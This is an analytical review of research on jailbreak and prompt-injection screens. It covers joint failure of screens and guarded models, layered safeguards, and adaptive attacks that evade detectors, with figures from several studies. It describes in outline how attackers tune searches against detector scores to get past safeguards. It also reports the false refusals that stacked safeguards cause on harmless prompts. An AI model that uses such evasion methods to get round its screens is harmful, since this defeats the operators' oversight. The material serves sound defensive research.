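Shared lineage seems to help predict whether a jailbreak will transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues made text attacks on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. The success rate for a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%. There was some sign that attacks transferred better to models built on the same underlying language model, but little sign that sharing an image component mattered. Lineage labels may therefore be like the similarity score, in that a match warns of shared weaknesses but a difference doesn't rule them out.

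### A screen that benefits from shared weaknesses

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that detects jailbreaks by relying on their tendency to work on more than one model. The screen sends each request to a very small language model before it reaches the large one. The small model writes several draft responses, and a classifier checks each draft together with the request. If too many drafts are unsafe, the system blocks the request. The drafts don't have to be good answers, because the user never sees them.

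The researchers first tested whether jailbreaks made for large models work on small ones. They made 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models and tried them on six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Prompts from one automated attack method transferred up to 88% of the time. Prompts from another transferred at most 53% of the time, and usually less than 20%. Susceptibility also varied among the small models. Of two 135-million-parameter models from the same developers, one was much less susceptible than the other.

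The screen can work despite low transfer rates because it only has to tell attacks from ordinary requests. The small models almost never wrote anything unsafe in response to a harmless prompt, so a few unsafe drafts are strong evidence of an attack. In the main tests, the system collected 20 drafts and blocked the request if more than 15% (at least four) were unsafe. If a jailbreak produced an unsafe draft 30% of the time and the drafts were independent, the screen would catch it about 89% of the time.

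Requiring several unsafe drafts before blocking a request makes it less likely that harmless requests are refused. If an innocent request had a 1% chance of producing an unsafe draft, a rule that blocked after one unsafe draft would refuse it about 18% of the time, while a rule that required four would almost never refuse it. But the stricter requirement also lets through more attacks that transfer weakly. At a 10% chance per draft, the four-draft rule would catch only about 13% of them. Real drafts aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Cai and colleagues found that collecting more drafts made little difference except under the single-draft rule.

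For a fair comparison, the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, screened the request alone, the request with drafts, or the request with the large model's actual response. Compared with screening the request alone, adding drafts from the better small model reduced missed attacks by 32.4%, averaged over two attack methods. Most of the benefit came from the method that transferred well, for which missed attacks fell by 57%, compared with 7.7% for the method that transferred poorly.

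The drafts also reduced missed attacks by an average of 17.4% compared with reading the large model's response, although the advantage was consistent for only one of the three large models. They were much faster. The draft screen took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, while waiting for the large model's full response took more than five minutes in the slowest case. (The experiments ran on a single graphics card, so a commercial service would probably see a smaller gap.)

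All three uses of the classifier admitted about 98% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the service described earlier would wrongly refuse about 20,000 of its million requests. The test prompts were ordinary requests for writing, reasoning and general knowledge. Harmless questions about security or medicine could well be refused more often, as the security prompts in PIDS-Bench were.

### Watching a model's behaviour or trusting its verdict

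A weakness shared by two models can help or hurt the defense, depending on what the system does with the first model's output. An ordinary screen gives only a verdict, so a trick that fools both it and the guarded model leaves no sign of the attack. In the draft system, a trick that fools both models makes the small model write something harmful, which a classifier can catch before the large model responds.

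The small model's refusals also count as warnings, so it can help detect an attack even when the attack doesn't fool it. It doesn't help when it neither refuses nor writes anything harmful, perhaps because it can't interpret the request. Very small models take little compute to run and are easy to fool, but they can't follow every request that the large model can.

The system also still depends on a classifier to judge the drafts. If that classifier shares a weakness with the guarded model, the attack can get through even when the small model's draft reveals it.

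An attacker who knows about the drafts must find an input that works on the large model while the small one's output still looks harmless. Differences between models are supposed to protect an ordinary screen, but here they help the attacker. Cai and colleagues argue that such attacks would be difficult because the models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test one. The Go program in the previous section also looked safe until researchers retrained the attacker against it.

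### Chat models are not screens

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, including Constitutional Classifiers. They give sensible reasons: operators can audit and update a separate classifier without retraining the main model, and the classifier doesn't have to balance helpfulness against safety. But these advantages don't show that the classifier has different weaknesses from the main model, and the study didn't test this, since all 20 of its models were chat models that write text.

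A screen and the model it guards might have less similar representations than two chat models do, because training a network to produce a label could change which inputs it treats as similar. But a screen fine-tuned from the guarded model, as the first Constitutional Classifiers were, starts with that model's representations, and these studies don't show how much of the similarity survives the new training. Researchers could measure it with the neighbour test, which needs only the activations of both networks. A low score wouldn't rule out shared weaknesses, though, because attacks still transferred strongly between some dissimilar chat models. A more direct test is to run the same attacks on both and count how many succeed against both.

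## How often a screen and the model behind it fail on the same input

The rate of joint failure depends on how often the screen and the guarded model each fail and how much their failures overlap. Giving the screen a different architecture from the model's is meant to reduce that overlap.

### Calculating joint failure

Suppose the screen admits a share *p*₁ of attacks, and the guarded model would respond harmfully to a share *p*₂ of the same attacks if there were no screen. The joint failure rate is

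*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures. A correlation of zero means that the failures are independent, so knowing that the screen admitted an attack says nothing about whether the model will fall for it. A positive correlation means that they fail together more often than chance would predict. The formula is exact for any two events that either happen or don't, whatever the reasons for the failures.

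If the screen admits 20% of attacks and the model fails on 10%, the joint failure rate is 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures and 0.12 is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation | Joint failure rate | Model's failure rate on the attacks the screen admits |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (lowest possible) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.67 (highest possible) | 10% | 50% |

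In the last row, every attack that works on the model also passes the screen. The screen blocks 80% of attacks but prevents no harm, because the model would have refused all the blocked attacks anyway. An operator who knew only the screen's catch rate couldn't tell this case from the others.

The joint failure rate can't exceed the model's failure rate of 10%, so the correlation can't exceed 0.67. This maximum depends on the two failure rates, so the same correlation can mean almost complete overlap for one pair and much less for another. A screen can still help when its failures are positively correlated with the model's. At a correlation of 0.5, this one reduces harmful answers from 10% to 8%, compared with the 2% expected if failures were independent.

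### Lessons from redundant software

Software engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same run once in a million runs.

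Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent.

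Each shared mistake involved programs from both universities, so the mistakes didn't come from one classroom. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which isn't always true at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They limited their conclusion to this application and didn't claim that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

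Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the mathematics of shared difficulty to pairs of intrusion detectors. Even if two detectors miss any particular attack independently, their misses may be correlated over all attacks, because the same attacks may be hard for both. The chance that both miss the next attack is then the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, across attacks, of their probabilities of missing each one.

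Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hard. Each detector catches every easy attack and misses 40% of the hard ones, so each misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent over all attacks, both would miss the same attack 4% of the time. If their misses are independent only among the hard attacks, both miss 16% of those, which is 8% of the total. If instead each detector missed 40% of a different half and caught everything in the other, no attack would get past both.

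Littlewood and Strigini call this last arrangement tailored diversity. It requires knowing what each detector misses, so they recommend measuring performance separately for each type of attack. Simply having different people build the two detectors offers much less assurance.

An attacker who learns which attacks are hard to detect will stop sending the easy ones. In the example, this doubles the joint miss rate from 8% to 16%, although neither detector has changed. Failure rates measured on one collection of attacks can therefore underestimate joint failure on the next.

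The same problem arises when several AI models vote on whether to approve an action. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, argue that adding different models makes the vote safer only if it measurably reduces how many can endorse the same wrong answer.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report that security advice for language models commonly recommends layers of protection, but that nobody had measured whether any two layers fail on different inputs. Their August preprint, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separates three quantities that are easy to confuse.

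A researcher can attack the screen and the model separately, with prompts designed for each, and check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both. This shows which requests are vulnerable, but not whether any single prompt gets past both, because the prompt that worked on the screen may be quite different from the one that worked on the model.

To measure whether two safeguards fail on the same input, a researcher has to send the same prompts to both. Of the three measurements, only this one fits the formula above. The remaining option is to attack the system with all its safeguards running, which is what a real attacker faces. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured vulnerable requests but described safeguards that failed on the same inputs.

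The researchers tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna and Llama-2. Vicuna, the main target, is much easier to jailbreak. For each safeguard, they used an automated search that accounted for the safeguard to evolve prompts for 100 harmful requests, and ran the search three times from different random starting points. They then repeated the experiment with a second attack, in which another language model revised its prompts based on the target's replies.

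The table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column comes from 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | What it does | Success of evolved prompts | Success of rewritten prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
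| Middle-layer probe | Reads the target's activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the target's activations | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard classifier | Uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to check prompt and response | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |

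Only the first five safeguards can block an input. The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the target generates its answer, so they aren't screens in the sense used here.

### Are the same requests vulnerable?

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the requests that succeeded against one with those that succeeded against the other. Among pairs that excluded the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Comparison with a control makes these correlations less convincing as evidence of shared weaknesses.

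As a control, the researchers repeated the same attack on Vicuna without a safeguard and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. With no safeguard present, this agreement must come from the requests, the search and the grading. Five pairs of safeguards had higher correlations, but by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the control differed by 0.094, so the experiment couldn't distinguish any pair's correlation from the correlation between repeated attacks without a safeguard.

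On Vicuna, most of the agreement between safeguards came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. After the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A different statistical method put the share explained by difficulty at 83%. On Llama-2, the first method gave only 34%, so how much difficulty matters depends on the target model.

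Shared difficulty produced the same pattern in redundant software. Joint failure does the same damage whether it comes from difficult inputs or from similar safeguards. But shared difficulty limits what a new architecture can achieve, because redesigning one safeguard won't make an easy request harder for the target model to answer.

Grading errors matter here because the differences are so small. A language model graded each response as harmful or not, and when the researchers gave it the same response twice, its grade changed 4.7% of the time. One researcher also labelled 618 responses by hand, mostly chosen because they were difficult, without seeing the model's grades, and marked more of them as harmful than the model had. With those labels, the control fell to 0.594 and none of the pairs without the guard classifier exceeded it, so the conclusion held.

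### Do the same prompts get through?

Alotaibi and Ahmed then collected 800 prompts from all their searches on Vicuna and sent the same set to every safeguard. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so the correlation of 1.000 between them is not evidence that they share weaknesses. A researcher could easily miss this without also running the prompts on the undefended model.

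These tests also nearly measure how often a screen and the model it guards fail on the same prompt, because the researchers recorded how undefended Vicuna responded to each one. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the 800 prompts. The guard classifier admitted only 14, and the published rates imply that 11 of those produced harmful answers. If the two failed independently, the expected number would be about 10, so there is no sign that they tend to fail together, but 14 prompts are too few to show much. The guard classifier also checked responses, so this wasn't a pure test of an input screen.

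The middle-layer probe on Llama-2 is more worrying. It blocked 514 of the 800 prompts collected for that model (64%), yet harmful answers with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. These figures imply that the probe stopped only about one in twenty of the prompts that would otherwise have produced harmful answers. Llama-2 would have handled nearly all the blocked prompts safely without the probe, a result close to the last row of the earlier table.

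The token-anomaly statistic blocked 295 prompts, far fewer than the probe, but its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520. That implies it stopped about two thirds of the prompts that would have worked, so this crude statistic prevented much more harm on these prompts than the probe did. When the search targeted the statistic itself, it blocked none of the resulting prompts and lost this advantage.

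The probe may have done poorly because it reads Llama-2's own activations. If those activations indicate harm mainly when Llama-2 is already going to refuse, the probe will mostly flag prompts that Llama-2 would have refused anyway. But the same pattern could arise if some requests are harder to attack successfully, with or without the probe. When the search targeted the probe, it failed to find a passing prompt for 48 of the 100 requests, and undefended Llama-2 had given a harmful answer to only one of those 48. Each set of 800 prompts came from a single run, so it's hard to say how stable these results are.

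### What happens when the safeguards run together

Testing each safeguard alone takes less effort than attacking the complete system, so an operator might try to predict the system's robustness from the separate results. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this by counting the requests that had succeeded against every safeguard individually. This count measures the actual overlap in failures, so the prediction doesn't depend on the safeguards failing independently.

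For the six safeguards without the guard classifier, the success rate predicted from separate tests was 47%. When the researchers attacked all six together, 57% of requests succeeded. The best single safeguard had allowed 65%, so the full set reduced attack success by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted reduction of about 17. On Vicuna, none of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards together allowed 6.3% of requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

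Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to safeguards interacting with each other, but luck in the search could explain much of them. Each run against undefended Vicuna succeeded on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.620 between runs, the formula implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict 67% for a "stack" with no safeguards, when an attacker would actually succeed 74% of the time. That 7-point gap is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, which ran from 7 to 9 points. When six separate runs are combined, a request is more likely to drop off the list by chance.

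Whatever the cause, the prediction overstates the system's safety. One search may fail to find a working attack for a request because of bad luck, and an attacker can search again.

### False refusals also combine

Two screens together wrongly block fewer harmless inputs when their errors overlap. If each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless inputs, together they block 20% when they never block the same ones and 10% when they always do. Screens that disagree more can catch more attacks, but they may also refuse more legitimate users.

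When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately on the 100 harmless prompts, 60 prompts drew a refusal from at least one safeguard. If the safeguards had refused independently of one another, that number would have been 81, so they were refusing many of the same prompts. When all seven ran together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the separate tests predicted a 90% refusal rate, and the complete system refused all but two.

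The harmless prompts were fixed and the result was the same in all three runs, so luck in a search can't explain this gap. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the priming prompt and the aggregator caused the extra refusals by changing how Vicuna generated its answers. An ordinary input screen leaves the text unchanged, so two such screens shouldn't create refusals that neither would make alone.

The prompts were also unusually likely to trigger refusals. The researchers set the filters and probes to block about 1% of 805 general instructions, but at the same threshold the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users would experience, though it is still very high for a system in which five of the seven safeguards barely affected the main attack.

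### The guard classifier under two attacks

The guard classifier reduced the success rate of the evolved prompts from 74% to 3%. It had no clear effect on the rewritten prompts, of which 19% succeeded with the classifier and 22% without any safeguard, a difference within the margin of error. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the classifier was still useful because about 81% of these attacks failed, but 78% failed without it.

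The evolutionary search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each request, compared with 24 for the rewriting attack. This difference probably explains why the rewriting attack did so much worse against undefended Vicuna. It can't explain why the rewriting attack's success rate was six times as high against the guard classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the evolved prompts still looked like jailbreaks to the guard classifier, while the rewritten ones looked like harmless requests.

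The two rates came from separate searches, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate. If they had come from the same prompts, the guard classifier would have let through nearly nine in ten of the rewritten prompts that worked on Vicuna. The searches against safeguards also had more total effort behind them, because they started from prompts that the undefended search had already found. A longer search against undefended Vicuna might have raised the 22%, which would mean the guard classifier was blocking more than this estimate suggests.

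The safeguards also ranked differently against the two attacks. The refusal-priming prompt made no difference to the evolved attack but worked best against the rewritten one, reducing its success rate to 7%. If an operator had tested only one attack, their choice of safeguard would have depended on which one they tested.

### When a screen almost never fails

A very good screen fails so rarely that measuring how its failures correlate with anything else is nearly impossible. Suppose a guarded model fails on 15 of 100 attacks and its screen admits one. The correlation is 0.24 if that attack is among the 15 and −0.04 if it isn't, so a single prompt determines whether the screen seems to share the model's weaknesses. If the screen admits no attacks, the formula divides by zero and the correlation is undefined.

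In the test of vulnerable requests, the guard classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110, far below the rest. This doesn't show that it had unusual weaknesses, because it blocked almost everything, and a screen that does that will have low correlations whatever its weaknesses are. When the researchers compared the guard classifier with itself across three runs on Llama-2, the correlations were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

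Counting joint failures directly avoids the undefined correlation, but it requires a lot of data. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards on Llama-2, none of 300 attempts succeeded. With a true success rate of 1%, 300 attempts would produce no successes about one time in twenty. If a screen and a model each failed on one attack in a thousand, showing that they failed together only once in a million would take several million attacks.

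In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish that redundant programs fail independently if those programs almost never fail. Likewise, a screen's independence from the model behind it is hardest to check when the screen rarely fails, and those are the screens operators most want to rely on. Attackers also change their methods, so even millions of tests only show how a screen and model handle the attacks used in them.

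### What the screen reads

The January 2026 production study by Cunningham and colleagues compared screens on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. They trained a probe on the model's activations and compared it with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text. One was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other came from an internal model about a third the size of Haiku. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model, with thresholds set so that each classifier refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

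The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in how they ranked the exchanges than the two external classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe's errors were more independent. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also let through fewer attacks than combining the two external classifiers, although the external pair cost more to run.

The result suggests that what a screen reads can matter more than whether it is a separate model. The two external classifiers were separate models of different sizes, yet their errors were less independent than those of a classifier paired with the probe, which could not work without the model it guarded. Both classifiers read text, while the probe read the internal state of a larger model. The probe also did worse when the researchers limited it to fewer of that model's layers, which suggests its strength came from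 the information in the activations.

Several details weaken this result. The correlation compared the classifiers' scores across all the exchanges, not just their mistakes, and two classifiers can rank attacks differently but still miss the same few. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it. That probably matters little for the combination of the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well. The classifiers read the model's responses as well as the prompts, so an input screen might behave differently. Finally, all the attacks were static.

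Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with another screen, but didn't report how often it failed on the same inputs as Claude itself. A probe could complement an external classifier and still share weaknesses with the model whose activations it reads, as the probe on Llama-2 may have done.

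## Attackers who design for the screen

An attacker who knows about a screen can search from the start for an input that the screen lets through and the guarded model answers harmfully. The image and Go studies showed that a low transfer rate is a poor predictor of how hard that search will be. This is the main objection to the claim that a differently built screen avoids the model's weaknesses.

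### What a second model takes away from the attacker

Adding a screen can only reduce the inputs available to an attacker, but some attacks will still succeed unless the screen blocks every input that works on the model. Blocking them all is hard because the screen must also let through nearly all harmless text, including questions about poisons and computer break-ins from people with good reasons to ask. There are so many possible texts that even a tiny fraction of them can contain many working attacks.

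Suppose one in a thousand of the jailbreaks made for a model also passes its screen. An attacker who ignores the screen needs about a thousand working jailbreaks to get one through. An attacker who can see how the screen responds may need far fewer, because they can keep only the changes that bring an input closer to passing. The operator would therefore learn almost nothing about the second attacker from the 0.1% transfer rate, even though it is accurate.

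Some researchers have tried to prove how hard such inputs must be to find. The tests below measure only what particular attackers managed.

### Ten detectors of altered images

By 2017 several teams had switched from trying to classify adversarial images correctly to trying to detect and reject them, as a screen does. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know there was a detector. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew how the defender had built and trained it, but had to develop attacks against a copy trained on different data.

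They measured the attacker's cost as distortion, the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one when each pixel value counts as a coordinate. A useful detector should at least force the attacker to change the image more. The tests used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Some of the results:

| How the detector worked | Images | Attacks caught when the attacker was unaware of it | Distortion a fully informed attacker needed (undefended → defended) |
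|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Checks whether the answer survives random changes to the network | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about fivefold, to 1.1 |

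The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner concluded that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The least effective designs used a second neural network to judge the image, so they are the most similar to today's screening classifiers.

Keeping the details secret didn't help much either. Against the retrained classifier, the attacker who practised on a copy succeeded 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same attack needed without a defence.

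Several detectors had looked good because their designers tested them on weak attacks. The one that read inner layers caught 99% of images from two simple methods but only 81% from a stronger attack, even though that attack made no attempt to evade detection. Another detector relied on the borders of digit images, which are nearly always blank. Altered digits had faint marks there, but an attacker could leave the border unchanged. Colour photographs had no such difference between original and altered images.

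The extra distortion an attacker needs is an early measure of how much harder a defense makes an attack, but a larger increase doesn't always hinder the attacker more. The random-changes detector made attacks on CIFAR-10 need five times the distortion, yet people still couldn't see the alterations. On MNIST, a detector that compared each image's internal representation with those of ordinary images raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, which was enough for people to start noticing. In a jailbreak, the attacker's comparable loss is a worse answer, like the drop in Claude's accuracy when attackers disguised their requests.

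Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for the random-changes detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of adversarial images. They then changed the mathematical goal that the attack optimised, and its success rate rose to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

### Combining weak detectors

An obvious response to a weak detector is to combine several that work differently. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against attackers who knew about every part.

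Two of the combinations used parts chosen to make up for each other's weaknesses. One compared the classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Reducing colours was meant to erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing was meant to erase large changes to a few. On MNIST, fooling the full combination took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less (0.601 against 0.945), probably because the search against the single part hadn't found the smallest changes that would work. The other combination used a general classifier and a set of specialists trained on different groups of digits. It raised the distortion needed by 81%, but the attacker still fooled it on every image, and the specialists all gave the same wrong label.

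The remaining test is the most useful for screens because it combined three detectors built by separate teams, all among Carlini and Wagner's ten, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The distortion an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small for people to see.

He and colleagues suspected that attacks were transferring between the detectors, and measured how often an image made to fool one also fooled another:

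| Attack made on | Also fooled the separate network | Also fooled the inner-layer network | Also fooled the representation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | | 92% |
| Representation detector | 21% | 18% | |

They took these figures as a reason combining the detectors added so little. But the two highest rates may only mean that the representation detector was useless on these photographs. Carlini and Wagner had found that it rated the altered image as more normal than the original 80% of the time. The other rates are between 18% and 51%, so many attacks that fooled one detector did not fool another. The attacker still fooled all three at once with a small increase in distortion.

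*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three defences are too few, and that the defences in a larger and more varied collection could make up for each other's failures. If the defences are screens, however, their false refusals could also add up.

### Published jailbreaks against current filters

Language-model screens have often done well in tests against attacks not designed to evade them, as happened in early work on image detection. Xin and colleagues collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran published jailbreak methods against seven models and checked the prompts and responses with six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every method.

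PromptGuard, one of the six filters, flagged every harmless prompt in the test, which weakens that finding. It wrongly blocked only 2.9% of harmless prompts in the PromptShield study, so its false alarm rate may depend on the kind of prompt or on how each team ran the filter. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the plain harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, flagged 99% and 14%, respectively.

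The result holds without PromptGuard. When o3 checked both the prompt and the response, no more than 9% of the prompts from any method got past it on any model. An operator would have to accept o3's false alarms, but the matched prompts are a hard test because they include requests such as one for a history of bomb technology.

Xin and colleagues also conclude that attacks which evade the filters tend to lose effectiveness, but there are clear exceptions. One method that disguised its requests succeeded on 76% of harmful goals against an unfiltered GPT-4o, and 39% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the attempts must have both succeeded against the model and passed the filter.

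In a small adaptive test in the same paper, the researchers modified one automated attack on Mistral-7B to count an attempt as successful only if the output also passed the moderation filter. With the filter in place, the original attack succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted one 88.3%. Without a filter, the rate was 97.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 2.5 rounds of revision instead of 1.8.

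Xin and colleagues see this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, even for attackers who adapt. But the attack needed only 38% more rounds, and its success rate fell by 9 points. It also adapted to the filter's check on the output, so the result is only indirect evidence about input screens.

### Searches aimed at prompt-injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues ran a larger adaptive test in 2025, attacking twelve defences, four of them detectors. Three of these, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and the PIGuard project, are small encoders fine-tuned from the BERT family. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The guarded models were much larger text-writing models, so this is close to a direct test of a screen that differs in architecture, size and task from the model it guards.

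Each model in the test controlled an agent that used tools such as email and a calendar, and the attacker's instruction was hidden in material the agent would read. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the instruction with the detector running, so the figures count only cases where both the model and the detector failed. The automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. It had access to the agent's output, the detector's confidence score and whether the detector had raised an alarm.

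| Detector | Guarded model | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median queries when successful | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
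| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| Model Armor | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 56% | 76 | 61% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 81% | 81 | 42% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

(The Protect AI rates leave out some tasks that its detector made impossible, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.)

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four detectors let through at least 90% of adaptive attacks. The detectors looked much stronger against the fixed attack, especially PIGuard, which blocked it completely. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a detector, so it couldn't measure how much protection any detector added.

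PIGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on both models, by 29 points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini. But the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the extra robustness would last if operators tuned the detectors to an acceptable rate of false alarms. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work and gave almost no protection.

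These results count heavily against the strong version of the first claim. A screen can differ from the guarded model in nearly every respect and still fail alongside it when an attacker searches for inputs that beat both. The results don't show whether those differences helped, because the test included no screens built like the guarded models for comparison.

### A detector that held up better

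In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for a detector they designed. It reads the guarded model's activations and tracks which known harmless prompts the input most resembles at each layer. A jailbreak tends to start near openly harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, while an ordinary prompt stays near harmless prompts throughout. The detector learns what normal paths through the layers look like and flags unusual ones.

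The detector still caught 85% of attacks on Vicuna-7B when the attacker had full knowledge of both the model and the detector. When the researchers tested HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that also reads activations, against an adaptive attack designed for it, its catch rate fell to nearly zero. The better detector has almost no architecture of its own, since it depends entirely on the guarded model's activations. If the result holds, what a detector measures may matter more than how much its network differs from the guarded model's.

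There is reason to be cautious about the 85%, because the team that built the detector also designed the attack on it, and based that attack on a single existing method. The detector uses rankings, which change in jumps, so an attack that improves an input in small steps gets little information about which changes help. The detector may therefore be hard to beat, or this attack may just be a poor test of it. He and colleagues beat the colour-reduction defence even though it had the same property.

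The main comparisons also allow false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts, which would be about 50,000 wrong refusals for the service with a million requests. Zhang and colleagues calculate joint success by multiplying the attack's success rate on the model by the share of attacks that escape detection. This assumes the two are independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Another recent defence has not yet been shown to withstand adaptive attackers. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model that deletes injected instructions from a document instead of blocking the whole document. Attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, with little loss of ordinary performance. They left out attacks that use optimisation, arguing that these are harder to mount against closed models, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated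 attacks might get through.

### What the attackers were given

A defender can argue that these tests gave attackers advantages they would lack against a deployed system. Carlini and Wagner's strongest attacker could see inside the detector, and the search by Nasr and colleagues received a score after every attempt. Neither attacker risked losing an account. A deployed system can hide the score, refuse without revealing which component triggered the refusal, and limit queries or suspend users. Withholding information can help, since the mixed image ensemble failed only when the attacker could see both models.

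This reply is somewhat persuasive. Nasr and colleagues say they were testing whether defences can be broken, not how hard it is, and they assumed ample computing power for that reason. Their success rates therefore don't show whether screens make attacks harder.

But attackers can also succeed by hand, without knowing which defences they might face. Nasr and colleagues held a competition for such attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent work and see whether they had succeeded, which is more than many products show. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both the participants and the automated search, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

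Hiding the score is also impossible when anyone can download the detector, as with PromptGuard. For Model Armor, which nobody can download, the median successful search against Gemini took only 22 queries. A query limit would have to be very strict to stop searches that short.

### What a fair test has to report

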